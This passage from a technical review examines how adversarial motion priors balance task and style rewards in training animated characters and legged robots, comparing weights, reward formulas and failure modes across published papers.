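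Style may have contributed to the low return, or the course may have been hard. On the stepping stones, where the character had to place its feet precisely, the return was 0.56 with jumping recordings and 0.43 with cartwheeling recordings. Measuring how much a style lowers the return on any of these courses would require the return of a task-only policy on the same course, which the paper's table of returns does not include.

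### Policies trained without recordings

Peng and colleagues trained policies without motion data on some of the tasks and plotted the learning curves beside AMP's. Task performance was comparable, but the task-only policies moved much less like living creatures, as the researchers show in a video.

This is the paper's best evidence that a character can move naturally with little loss in task performance. With half of the total weight on style, the character did about as well at its task as one trained on the task reward alone. Together with the heading experiments, this result suggests that equal weights do little harm when the recordings contain movements that suit the task, but can do a lot of harm otherwise.

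The comparison also included a latent space model, which handles style without a weighted sum. In the first stage of training, a low-level controller learns to track the recordings, which took 300 million time steps. In the second, a high-level controller learns the task by sending the low-level one a code for the kind of movement to make, and it receives only the task reward. The second stage learned faster than AMP, because even random codes tend to produce organised movement. But the high-level controller can send codes unlike any used to train the low-level one, and the resulting movement can look unnatural. Task and style therefore still conflicted in this model, since the task reward gave the high-level controller an incentive to leave the range of natural movement.

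These judgements about naturalness all come from watching the characters. The paper gives no naturalness score, from a panel of viewers or from a formula, for any policy that performs a task. The difference from the task-only policies may be too large for anyone to dispute, but a video cannot show how much naturalness was lost in gaining the last few points of task return. Even if the experiments had tested several weights, they would have measured only task return and not naturalness.

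The style reward would not have filled the gap, because each AMP policy trains against its own discriminator. If one policy averaged 0.6 and another 0.7, that would not show that the second moves more naturally, since its discriminator might just have been weaker. Comparing policies requires a measure that stays the same for all of them. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, later built style priors that stay fixed and that designers can reuse across tasks.

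### Failures under the style reward alone

The researchers measured resemblance in a simpler experiment, in which the character imitates a single clip and has no task, equivalent to a task weight of zero. The pose error is the average distance, in metres, between each joint of the character and the same joint in the recording, with both positions measured relative to the pelvis. Since AMP does not keep the character in time with the clip, the researchers first stretched or compressed the two motions in time to align them as closely as possible.

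Tracking, the DeepMimic method, had lower error than AMP on 12 of the 14 humanoid clips, though the gap was often small. For walking, the error was 0.018 metres with tracking and 0.030 metres with AMP. AMP did better on a spin and a side flip.

AMP's character learned to shuffle forwards instead of performing the front flip, and its error was 0.425 metres, compared with 0.278 for tracking. The three AMP runs differed by only about 0.01, which suggests that they all learned much the same behaviour. The flip was difficult for tracking too, and 0.278 was its worst result on the humanoid.

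Tracking can discourage such safe but useless solutions by ending an episode as soon as the character's pose strays too far from the recording. A character that shuffles instead of flipping then soon stops earning reward. AMP cannot use this rule because it does not specify which pose the character should be in at a given moment.

In *MimicKit*, Peng later compared AMP with DeepMimic again, with five seeds per clip and the rule for ending bad episodes early switched off for both. DeepMimic was still much more accurate on a backflip, with an average error of 0.111 metres against AMP's 0.267. On a cartwheel, however, AMP averaged 0.076 with a spread of 0.006, while DeepMimic averaged 0.144 with a spread of 0.153, so some of DeepMimic's runs must have gone far worse than others. The results suggest that part of tracking's earlier reliability came from that rule, although the errors are not comparable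 with those from 2021 because the newer measure also includes the position of the whole body.

The second failure occurred when Peng and colleagues removed the velocities from the discriminator's input. A character that was supposed to roll along the ground lay still in a fixed pose instead. In principle, each joint's velocity can be worked out from two consecutive poses, but the discriminator did not make enough use of this information. It apparently accepted a motionless body in a mid-roll pose as close enough to a real roll. When the velocities were restored, the character rolled with a pose error of 0.088 metres.

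Style was the only reward in both of these failures, so a designer could not have fixed them by giving it more weight. In the front flip, the character failed to find the movement that would have scored well, and in the roll, the score itself was wrong. When a character with a task moves strangely, the task weight may be too high, but either of these problems could also be the cause. In that case, raising the style weight may only strengthen the incentive to shuffle or lie still.

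### Mode collapse

Peng and colleagues also warn that AMP is prone to mode collapse, a common problem in adversarial training. Given a large and varied set of recordings, the policy may imitate only a few movements and ignore others that would suit the task better. Edward Ma, who led the project with Peng, told SIGGRAPH that the adversarial training was the hardest part of the work, citing mode collapse as a well-known reason.

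Collapse can produce the same neglect as the walking-only data, even though the recordings contain everything the task needs. The style reward does little to prevent it. Suppose the recordings are half walking and half running, and the policy only walks. It then walks twice as often as the recordings do, and with an ideal discriminator it earns a style reward of about 0.56 per step, compared with 0.75 for perfect imitation. The collapsed policy therefore earns about three quarters of the available style reward while learning only one gait.

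*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a review of imitation methods, describes a related difficulty early in training, when the policy's movements are so unlike the recordings that the discriminator can quickly become overconfident. In AMP, the style reward could then be close to zero for nearly everything the character tries, leaving the policy with little indication of which attempts were better.

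The review also describes methods that label each clip with its type of movement and give the label to both the policy and the discriminator. The policy can still collapse within one type, for instance by learning only one way to run, but walking will not pass the discriminator when the label is running. These methods require someone to label the recordings. *HuMBLE* mentions another approach, in which the policy learns a set of codes for different skills and a second controller chooses among them.

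In the heading task with mixed recordings, the policy did not collapse to one gait. The task reward probably helped, because the commands ranged from 1 to 5 metres per second and a character with only one gait would have missed many of them. If the command had always been 1 metre per second, the character could have stopped running altogether without losing any task reward.

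## Walking robots trained with no style reward

At a style weight of zero, only the task reward and any penalties added to it shape the movement. Flailing is harmless for an animated character but may burn out a robot's motors. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied AMP to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and compared it with a task-only policy and with hand-written style terms. The comparison is clear, but the results may not carry over to humanoids, which are much easier to tip over.

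The task was to follow commands for velocity $v^*$ and turning rate $\omega^*$, with forward speeds from −1 to 2 metres per second:

$$r^G = w^v \exp(-\lVert v^* - v\rVert) + w^\omega \exp(-|\omega^* - \omega|)$$

The AMP policy had a weight of 0.35 on this reward and 0.65 on style. Its discriminator learned the style from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd. The hand-written version used 13 terms from earlier work by Rudin and colleagues. Most were penalties, such as those on torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls. One rewarded long steps.

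The researchers measured speed and cost of transport in simulation. Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, and they counted only the motors' positive mechanical work as energy.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task only | Speed, hand-written | Speed, AMP | Cost, task only | Cost, hand-written | Cost, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
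| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The task-only policy followed the commands most accurately, and its average speed was always within 0.02 metres per second of the commanded speed. The AMP policy was always slightly slow and the hand-written one always slightly fast, each by an average of 0.06 metres per second.

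The task-only policy moved by vibrating its legs at high speed and hammering its feet on the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. At the lowest speed, it used 13 times as much energy per metre as the AMP policy. Escontrela and colleagues judged the movement too violent for the real robot, so they ran this policy only in simulation. The AMP policy ran on the robot and changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

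The vibration earned very little extra reward. If the average speeds in the table reflect the error at every moment, the exponential speed term is about 0.98 for the task-only policy and 0.94 for the AMP policy. If the AMP gait also scored 0.5 higher on style, its weighted total of speed and style would be higher at any task weight below about 0.92. A much smaller style weight than 0.65 might therefore have stopped the vibration, but the paper reports only one pair of weights.

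The shape of the task reward may also have contributed. Because the formula uses the error itself and not its square, an error of 0.06 metres per second lowers the reward by about 0.06. The formula in the original AMP paper would lower it by less than 0.001. A policy with no other reward therefore had a real incentive to remove the last few centimetres per second of error, even if the resulting movement was strange.

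### A humanoid under heavy pushes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, made a similar comparison on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. ADP stands for adversarial dynamics priors. It keeps AMP's training method but replaces the poses and joint velocities that the discriminator judges with these quantities:

- the velocity of the centre of mass
- the body's angular momentum, and how fast its horizontal part is changing
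- the force on each foot, as a fraction of the robot's weight
- whether each foot is on the ground

The discriminator scores the forces over eight successive time steps. Unlike AMP's discriminator, it also receives the command and the current error in following that command, so it can score the same forces high for one command and low for another.

An optimisation program computed the reference gaits for a simplified robot, a single rigid body with two feet pushing on the ground. For the AMP baseline, the researchers converted the same gaits into full-body poses. Using the same gaits isolates the effect of what the discriminator evaluates, but no policy in the comparison learned from human recordings.

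One of the other two baselines was plain reinforcement learning with only the task reward. The other, a "dynamics reward", used ADP's features but no discriminator. Instead, a fixed formula rewarded the policy for staying close to the averages of groups of reference movements.

In simulation, the researchers instantly changed the robot's velocity by 3 metres per second in one of four directions, which corresponds to an impulse of 99 newton-seconds. The threshold in the table is the largest impulse at which a policy is supposed to stay upright in more than 80% of trials.

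| Training | 80% threshold (N·s) | Trials without a fall | Velocity error (m/s) | Recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.5 | 5.5% | 2.89 | 10.52 |
| Dynamics reward | 66.0 | 14.1% | 2.68 | 9.73 |
| AMP | 99.0 | 73.4% | 1.30 | 4.76 |
| ADP | 115.5 | 91.4% | 0.84 | 2.48 |

Each fall adds a fixed penalty to the last two columns, so both largely reflect how often a policy falls. A straight line through the fall rates and velocity errors of the plain and ADP policies predicts an error of 2.68 for the dynamics reward and 1.27 for AMP, almost exactly the reported values. The velocity errors are therefore weak evidence that the plain policy follows commands badly, and the table can't show how well it walks when nobody pushes it.

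Two of the AMP figures also conflict. A threshold of 99 newton-seconds should mean that AMP succeeds in more than 80% of trials at that impulse, but its success rate there is 73.4%. The AMP and ADP thresholds differ by 16.5 newton-seconds, which is only one step in the impulses tested.

The main evidence on movement quality is how the torso behaves after a sideways push. With AMP, it rocked by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. With ADP, the tilt fell below 3 degrees within about 1 to 1.5 seconds. This measures steadiness, but a steady robot can still walk unlike a person. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ADP does not explicitly enforce natural joint movement, and their hardware trials were demonstrations without measurements.

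ADP's lead also depends on its settings. Its success rate was 49.2% with a window of 4 steps and 33.6% with 16 steps, both well below AMP's. Features closer to the physics of balance did not guarantee a better policy.

### Could penalties have done the same job?

In both papers, the policy with the simplest reward did worst. This may show that robots need a motion prior, or only that the task reward was poor. A designer can penalise torque or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) if the robot vibrates, and can penalise posture if it crouches.

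The A1 results largely support the second explanation. Hand-written terms removed 92% to 96% of the difference in energy use between the task-only and AMP policies, depending on the speed. Escontrela and colleagues therefore showed that something had to discourage the vibration, but that hand-written terms could do so without recordings. The AMP policy still used 21% to 32% less energy than the policy with hand-written terms. The researchers attribute this to efficient movements that dogs have evolved, though better-tuned penalties might also have narrowed the gap.

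An earlier experiment with the same model of robot makes that possibility more credible. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used no recordings, and its only penalty on effort was for energy. They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, and all three gaits worked on the real A1. Without the energy penalty, the policies produced high-frequency foot tapping, much like Escontrela's task-only policy.

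Their reward function also avoids encouraging the robot to stand still. It subtracts 20 times the error in forward speed and adds a survival bonus of 20 times the commanded speed. These terms cancel when the robot is motionless, so standing still earns about zero reward and moving forward can earn more. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and then began to walk.

The energy penalty alone was not enough. On flat ground, all 10 training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits, and the researchers needed slightly uneven terrain to get good ones. When they trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, so they had to start its training by having it copy the three separate policies. Escontrela and colleagues trained a single policy across a wide range of speeds, so the recordings may have supplied a variety of gaits, among other things.

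Lee and colleagues' baselines provide less evidence about penalties. The researchers tuned the additional rewards of the other three methods for recovery from pushes, but the plain policy had none to tune. Their general formula includes a term for smoothness and similar penalties, but they describe the plain policy as trained only with task rewards, so it is unclear whether that policy used the term. The dynamics reward, a hand-written formula for matching reference movements, was a poor substitute for a discriminator, but a carefully tuned penalty on tilt or torque might have worked better.

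### Penalties with and without AMP on the G1

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* provides a fairer test on a humanoid. Its baseline reward for the G1 has two terms for following commands, a small bonus for staying upright and 11 penalties, including ones on energy, joint acceleration and posture. The researchers trained three seeds with this reward alone and three with AMP added, using 127 clips of human walking for the AMP version.

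On forward commands in simulation, the penalised policy without AMP had an average velocity error of 0.11 metres per second, against 0.26 with AMP. It failed to make progress in 0.02% of episodes, against 16% with AMP, although that figure varied widely between seeds. Both versions walked on the real robot. In simulation, AMP lowered the cost of transport by about 12% when the policies were matched for walking speed. On hardware, it lowered the cost by about 10% for forward walking, but that figure comes from one policy of each kind and only a few runs.

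The robot walked with bent knees without AMP, but stood straighter and swung its arms more naturally with it. The penalties were therefore enough for a usable gait, and adding AMP made the gait more humanlike but considerably less reliable.

That drawback is surprising with a nominal style weight of 0.1. It may arise because the program multiplies the baseline terms by the time step, 0.02 seconds, before adding them. The paper leaves unclear whether the program does the same to the style reward. If it does not, a perfect step earns at most about 0.04 from the baseline terms and 0.1 from style, so the effective weighting would favour style.

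*RuN* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared G1 policies using a direct measure of resemblance, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the robot's movements with those of a set of human recordings. Lower is better. A standard baseline without motion data scored 3.87 and AMP scored 2.82. The velocity error was 0.273 metres per second for the baseline and 0.290 for AMP, but the paper gives no spread across training runs, so this difference could be noise.

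Their own method, which learns small corrections to generated human motion, had a distance of 0.88. Without the motion generator, but with 11 penalties still in the reward, the distance rose to 2.66, which is not close to human movement but is slightly better than AMP's result. On this evidence, a learned style reward does not always beat a long list of penalties, though good use of motion data can beat both.

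Penalties are also hard to weight. According to *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025), a heavy energy penalty can make a robot ignore its speed commands or stop moving. *ECO* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which designers keep energy penalties so small that the penalties barely reduce excessive torque.

Rewards with many terms are harder to tune. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but its own much shorter list still produced policies that worked on real robots. Many systems combine hand-written penalties with a learned style reward. *T-GMP* (2026) penalizes jerky actions in addition to using a style reward, and reports that the style reward makes the policy much less sensitive to the weights of the other terms.

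Penalties also cannot easily specify a particular style. Many gaits use low torque and move the joints smoothly, and penalties of this kind would not produce the zombie walk that AMP learned from a single clip. This may not matter for a robot that only has to walk efficiently, but it is the strongest reason to use recordings when training an animated character or a robot that should move like a person.

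### Energy, torque and smoothness as measures of naturalness

Energy use is the most common substitute for a measure of naturalness. It revealed the A1's vibration immediately, but it is much less informative once a gait is reasonably efficient. The researchers who compared G1 policies with and without AMP point out that cost of transport does not distinguish long strides from a rapid shuffle at the same speed. It also leaves out the electrical energy that motors lose as heat, which can be large when a robot holds a deep crouch, even though the robot is doing no mechanical work.

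A total also doesn't show how the work is divided among the joints. On the G1, AMP reduced the knee's share of the positive work done by the hip, knee and ankle from 31% to 17%, close to the human range of 14% to 17%. The ankle's share doubled to 11%, but in people it is 40% to 50%. Part of that gap arises because human tendons store and return energy, and the robot has no tendons. An efficient robot gait may therefore differ from an efficient human one.

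Energy figures are hard to compare between papers because they calculate work differently. Escontrela and colleagues count only positive work, the G1 study adds the absolute values of positive and negative work, and Fu and colleagues use a net sum, so negative work from braking offsets some of the positive work. The G1 figures also exclude episodes in which the robot travelled less than half a metre, which leaves out some of AMP's worst episodes.

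Torque and smoothness are flawed measures of natural motion in different ways. Low torque can mean a relaxed walk or a robot that hardly moves, while a natural jump needs a lot of torque. Smoothness is often measured as low joint acceleration, which gives a perfect score to a robot that stands still and can penalise the sharp foot contacts of an ordinary run.

One measure can also improve while another worsens. In *PhySA* (2026), a reward designed to smooth a simulated humanoid's movement reduced joint acceleration and cut mechanical power by 43% compared with its baseline, but increased torque. Episodes lasted about 1.9 seconds on average, too short to show whether the humanoid had a stable gait.

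## Weights used in published systems and how they are tuned

Unlike the original AMP experiments and those on the A1, *Learning to Walk in Costume* compares several weights, reporting scores for eight settings on one humanoid, Cosmo. The robot plays a film character. Its head weighs 4 of its 25 kilograms, and its protective shells restrict its joints and can be damaged if a foot lands at a bad angle.

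The hand-written part of Cosmo's reward has three groups of terms. The motion terms discourage jerky joint commands, the task terms reward following the commanded velocity, and the safety terms reward flat, well-lifted feet that do not stumble. The style reward is multiplied by its own coefficient and added to these terms. For each setting, the researchers trained five seeds and scored each group from 0 to 1. They also scored the style of every policy with the same baseline discriminator, which makes the style scores comparable. A style score closer to zero means a better match.

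| Style coefficient | Motion | Task | Safety | Average | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.733 | −0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.715 | 0.729 | −0.412 |
| 0.7 | 0.724 | 0.738 | 0.696 | 0.719 | −0.372 |
| 0.9 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.719 | −0.378 |

Each average here is calculated from the three scores beside it. The paper prints 0.720 for the coefficient of 0.5 and 0.729 for 0.7, but these two averages appear to be swapped.

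The researchers judged 0.4 the best setting overall. Raising the coefficient to 0.9 lowered the safety score by 0.041 and brought the movement closer to the recordings, although the match was no better than at 0.7. Each of the first three scores has a spread of about 0.11. If that is the standard deviation across the five seeds, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 0.07, and the drop in safety could be due to chance. The improvement in style match is more credible because that score has a spread of only about 0.03.

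The scores show no sudden switch anywhere in this range. More than doubling the style coefficient left Cosmo with much the same task score. The division of weight among the hand-written terms mattered more:

| Motion / task / safety weights | Motion | Task | Safety | Average | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.4 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.720 | −0.392 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.567 | 0.699 | −0.366 |
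| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.678 | −0.358 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.678 | 0.739 | 0.699 | 0.705 | −0.381 |

The paper does not state the order of the three weights, but the scores fit the order given here. The researchers preferred the first row, whose weights sum to 1.1. Both settings with a safety weight of 0.2 scored about 0.13 lower on safety, roughly two standard errors, and the same drop in two separately trained settings is unlikely to be due to chance. The task score hardly changed, rising by 0.001 when the task weight doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

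When the researchers removed either the stumble reward or the foot-height reward in a separate test, Cosmo took faster steps and its feet hit the ground with sharp spikes in force. This suggests how the robot moves when its safety score is low.

Surprisingly, halving the safety weight (last column) improved the style match by 0.015 to 0.034, a good part of the 0.048 gained with the best style coefficient. The safety terms and the recordings probably conflict. The researchers fitted human motion to Cosmo's skeleton without allowing for its wide shells, so the foot shells pass through each other in the resulting clips. A strong safety reward pulls the policy away from such clips, so the influence of the style coefficient depends partly on the safety weight.

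### Nominal weights in eight systems

Most other sources give only one setting. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a Unitree G1 learns to walk with a weight of 0.3 on the task and 1.0 on style. Menlo's *Tutorial 7*, a developers' guide to training the Asimov humanoid, recommends 0.7 for the task and 0.3 for style. *Manipulate as Human* (Ma, Tian and Gao, 2025) uses 0.6 and 0.4 to teach a robot arm to hammer a nail. An example script in skrl, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, sets the task weight to 0 and the style weight to 1, so the simulated humanoid only imitates.

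| System | Task weight | Style weight | Task reward per step, before weighting | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Policy, Many Styles* (G1) | 0.3 | 1.0 | One term for speed in a target direction | Five measured quantities |
| *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (G1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most about 0.04 | Least squares, 0 to 1 |
| *T-GMP* (Kuavo) | 5.0 and 3.0 on two terms | Not given | 0 to 1 for each term | Least squares, 0 to 1 |
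| Menlo (Asimov) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Not given | Not given |
| *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Cosmo) | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | Logarithm, no lower limit |
| AMP (simulated humanoid) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Least squares, 0 to 1 |
| Ma and colleagues (robot arm) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 to about 100,000 | Least squares, 0 to 1 |
| skrl example (simulated humanoid) | 0 | 1.0 | Unused | Doubled before weighting |

Cosmo's row combines the best settings from the two comparisons above. The missing value in the *T-GMP* row is not unusual. *SWAP* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a four-legged robot that jumps gaps and climbs boxes, lists weights for 16 reward terms but none for its AMP style reward. Anyone reproducing either system would have to guess the number that sets the balance between task and style reward.

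The weights don't always add up to 1 either. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) leaves the task reward unscaled and multiplies the style reward by a coefficient $\lambda$ before adding it. If the two rewards were the same as Menlo's, dividing Menlo's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by 0.7 would give the equivalent $\lambda$, about 0.43. Differences in the ranges and shapes of the rewards make weights much harder to compare.

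### Calculating the effective weight

Rearranging the condition for a tie between two behaviours gives a rough measure of which reward decides between them:

$$\frac{w^S\,\Delta r^S}{w^G\,\Delta r^G}$$

where $\Delta r^S$ is the difference in style reward between the two behaviours and $\Delta r^G$ is the difference in task reward. If one behaviour is better on style and the other on the task, a ratio above 1 means that style wins.

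Some programs also remove the overall scale of the rewards from the policy update. Rofunc, another open-source library, subtracts the average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, so doubling both the task and style rewards barely changes the update.

The task side of the ratio depends on both the shape of the formula and the weight. Many locomotion systems reward speed with an exponential of the squared error $e$, but the widths differ. The next table shows how much reward a robot loses per step when its speed is off by 0.3 or 1 metre per second. It leaves out any overall task weight, except for AMP, whose 0.5 is the only weight on the term.

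| System | Formula | Nominal weight | Loss at 0.3 m/s | Loss at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T-GMP* | $\exp(-e^2)$ | 5.0 | 0.43 | 3.16 |
| *DAMP* | $\exp(-5e^2)$ | 1.2 | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| *SWAP* | $\exp(-e^2/0.15)$ | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| AMP | $\exp(-0.25e^2)$ | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The first three weights differ by a factor of five, but a small error lowers the reward by almost the same amount in all three systems. *T-GMP*'s weight does make a difference at larger errors. In AMP, the same small error lowers the reward by only about a fortieth as much. If the style reward has a coefficient of 1, a loss of 0.43 equals a fall in AMP's style reward from 0.75 to 0.32. A policy trained on one of the first three formulas could therefore give up more than half its style reward to remove an error of 0.3 metres per second. An AMP character, with its equal weights, would give up only about 0.02.

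Scaling rewards by the time step can reverse the balance between task and style without changing any number in the table of weights. With perfect tracking, *T-GMP*'s two task terms are worth 8 per step, against at most 1 for style if the style coefficient is also 1. Some programs multiply the hand-written terms by the length of a time step, as the G1 study with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 does. At 50 steps a second, the 8 would become 0.16. If the style reward were not scaled too, the ratio would go from 8 to 1 in favour of the task to about 6 to 1 in favour of style.

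### Three style formulas and their ranges

The style side varies just as much. Let $p$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a movement comes from the recordings. For AMP's score $D$, which runs from −1 to 1 with an ideal discriminator, $p$ is $(D+1)/2$, and the least-squares reward becomes $1-(1-p)^2$. Zheng and colleagues' formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\sigma(D))$, gives $(1+p)/2$ if $\sigma(D)$ is that probability. Two logarithmic forms are also in use. Rofunc offers $-\ln(1-p)$, and the text of *Learning to Walk in Costume* gives $\ln p$. (A table in the same paper has $-\ln p$, which would reward unnatural movement and is presumably a misprint.)

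| $p$ | Least squares | $(1+p)/2$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ | $\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2.30 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 4.61 | −0.01 |

The least-squares and sigmoid style rewards cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic reward, $-\ln(1-p)$, has no upper limit in theory. Rofunc's code keeps $1-p$ from falling below 0.0001, which caps the reward at about 9.2. If the task reward has a maximum of 1 and the two rewards have equal weights, one step with the highest style reward could then count for more than nine steps with a perfect task reward.

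The formulas also differ in which stage of improvement they reward most. Going from $p = 0.1$ to 0.5, which might mean replacing a flailing gait with a plausible one, gains 0.56 under least squares, 0.59 under $-\ln(1-p)$ and 1.61 under $\ln p$. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.24, 1.61 and 0.59 respectively. Most of the gain under $\ln p$ therefore comes from correcting plainly wrong movement, while most of the gain under $-\ln(1-p)$ comes from refining movement that is already plausible. Cosmo and the robot arm both use a coefficient of 0.4, but it multiplies quite different rewards.

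The discriminator's training targets also change the reward's range. If the sigmoid form used a discriminator trained towards −1 and 1, like AMP's, $\sigma(D)$ would only run from 0.27 to 0.73 and the reward from 0.63 to 0.87. DAMP trains its discriminator towards −0.5 and 0.5. With AMP's formula, those two scores would give rewards of 0.44 and 0.94, a range half as wide as usual. The DAMP paper prints the formula as $\max(0, 1 - D/4)$, which is probably another misprint because it falls as the movement becomes more natural.

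Libraries may add one more multiplier. Rofunc's code multiplies the style reward by a "discriminator reward scale" before applying the style weight, and skrl's example sets a scale of 2. With that scale and both weights set to 0.5, the style reward's coefficient would be twice the task reward's.

The style terms in *One Policy, Many Styles* are physical measurements such as arm speed, power (with a range of 800 watts) and foot height (with a range of 0.2 metres). The paper describes rescaling them all to between 0 and 1 for its evaluation metrics. If training used the raw values at equal weights, saving one watt would add five times as much reward as lifting the foot through its whole range.

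### A stronger discriminator

The effective weight changes during training even when every formula and multiplier is fixed. For example, a drop in the discriminator's score from 0 to −0.9 cuts AMP's style reward from 0.75 to about 0.10. The effect on the policy depends on the scores that alternative behaviors receive.

If the discriminator scores a natural gait 0 and an unnatural one −0.9, their style rewards differ by 0.65. Later in training, the discriminator may learn to detect the remaining faults in the natural gait and score it −0.9, while the unnatural gait falls to −1 and receives no style reward. The difference is then only 0.10. If the unnatural gait receives 0.2 more task reward, the natural gait has the higher total reward at first for any task weight below about 0.77, but later only for weights below about 0.33. At equal weights, the total reward therefore switches from favouring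 the natural gait to favouring the unnatural one, even though the weights and both gaits are unchanged.

An overconfident discriminator weakens the style reward, though the designer might expect the reward to become stricter. The gradient penalty counteracts this. A designer who sees unnatural movement late in training and raises the style weight may be compensating for a discriminator that no longer distinguishes bad movement from worse movement.

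### A hammer blow worth 60,000

The robot arm is the most extreme case in the table of weights. Ma and colleagues built its task reward from two terms. One rises from 0 to 1 as the hammer approaches the nail. The other reaches 1 when the blow has the desired force, but it has a weight of 100,000 within the task reward. The episode ends when the hammer hits the nail.

A hard enough blow to the nail earns about 60,000 after multiplication by the task weight of 0.6. An episode lasts at most 152 steps, so the style reward, with its weight of 0.4, can never add up to more than 61. The blow therefore earns about 1,000 times as much as the style reward can, although the nominal weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Such a large reward for hitting may be useful, because an arm that hovered beside the nail in a perfectly human manner could collect up to the full style reward, and with a small reward for hitting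 it might have learned to wait.

Style still had a clear influence. The Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two paths are, between the arm's movement and the human one was 0.29 with AMP and 1.36 without it. This is probably because the force term stops rising at the desired force. Once the arm can reliably hit that hard, all its successful blows receive the same 60,000, and the style reward determines which of them score higher. Ma and colleagues similarly say that the task reward guides the early stage of training and the discriminator gives the movement its human style later.

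A reward's range is therefore a poor guide to its influence when one of the rewards saturates. Saturation might also explain why Cosmo's task score barely changed with the task weight, if the robot already followed the slow commands about as well as it could at every setting.

### How developers choose and adjust the weights

Published accounts describe trial and error more often than a procedure. Ma and colleagues adjusted the proportion by hand before training. The researchers who used weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the G1 chose them so that following commands would remain the main objective and AMP would only help with coordination. Because of the time step, the weights may have had the opposite effect.

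Menlo's developers chose AMP partly because it keeps the task and style rewards separate, which lets them balance the two. Their earlier policy, trained without motion data, followed commands and withstood pushes, but it limped slightly and moved cautiously. Improving it further would have required difficult reward tuning. Their report is anecdotal and gives no measurements of the limp before or after the change.

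Before working on walking, the Cosmo team trained a policy to keep its balance under random pushes, with a single stable pose as the only recording. Correct behaviour is easy to recognise in that task, and the team used it to find which parameters the robot was most sensitive to. They later used the same test to help transfer settings between their two copies of the robot. For walking, they tested different splits of the hand-written terms and different style coefficients in separate sets of runs. These accounts share no common order for adjusting the weights.

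During training, Rofunc records the average task reward, the average style reward and their weighted sum, along with the losses of the policy, the critic and the discriminator. These records could help distinguish some of the failures described earlier. If a robot stands still, a high style reward suggests that the discriminator classifies standing as natural, while a collapsed style reward suggests that the discriminator may have become too strong. Averages do not show the effective weight, but recording the spread of each weighted reward would give a better indication of it.

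### Robots that stall, jitter or limp

When something goes wrong, the reported fix is often a new reward term or better data, and the balance between task and style rewards stays the same.

*Robust Robot Walker* (2024) trains a four-legged robot to cross small obstacles that can trap its legs. The reward includes a least-squares style term and a separate "stall" term to keep the robot from stopping. Lan and colleagues describe a stall with a different cause, in which some comparison policies without left-right symmetry built into their networks ended up pushing uselessly against the box they were meant to climb. The researchers attribute this to the policies avoiding the penalties for falling, and building symmetry into the networks fixed it. This looks like the kind of local optimum that leads policies to stand still, and a heavier task weight might not have helped, since the policies had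 never learned to climb the box.

Jitter has at least two documented causes. *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* (2024) combines a style reward with an action prior, which uses a demonstration to restrict the joint positions the policy can choose. With the action prior alone, joint angles were within 0.17 radians of the demonstration on average, but the robot oscillated rapidly around a fixed pose because the prior limited where the joints could be but not how they moved over time. On the real robot, a style reward was not enough to stop high-frequency vibration, so the researchers also had to penalize rapid changes of action.

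Cosmo's rapid stepping came from leaving out training clips of a conventional controller walking at a continuous range of speeds. Without them, the policy took quick, shallow steps and could not accelerate smoothly from standing, because the human recordings covered only a few fixed speeds. Without the standing clip, the robot almost jumped when it started to walk. When these clips were missing, the researchers found that hand-written rewards alone did not produce proper foot movements.

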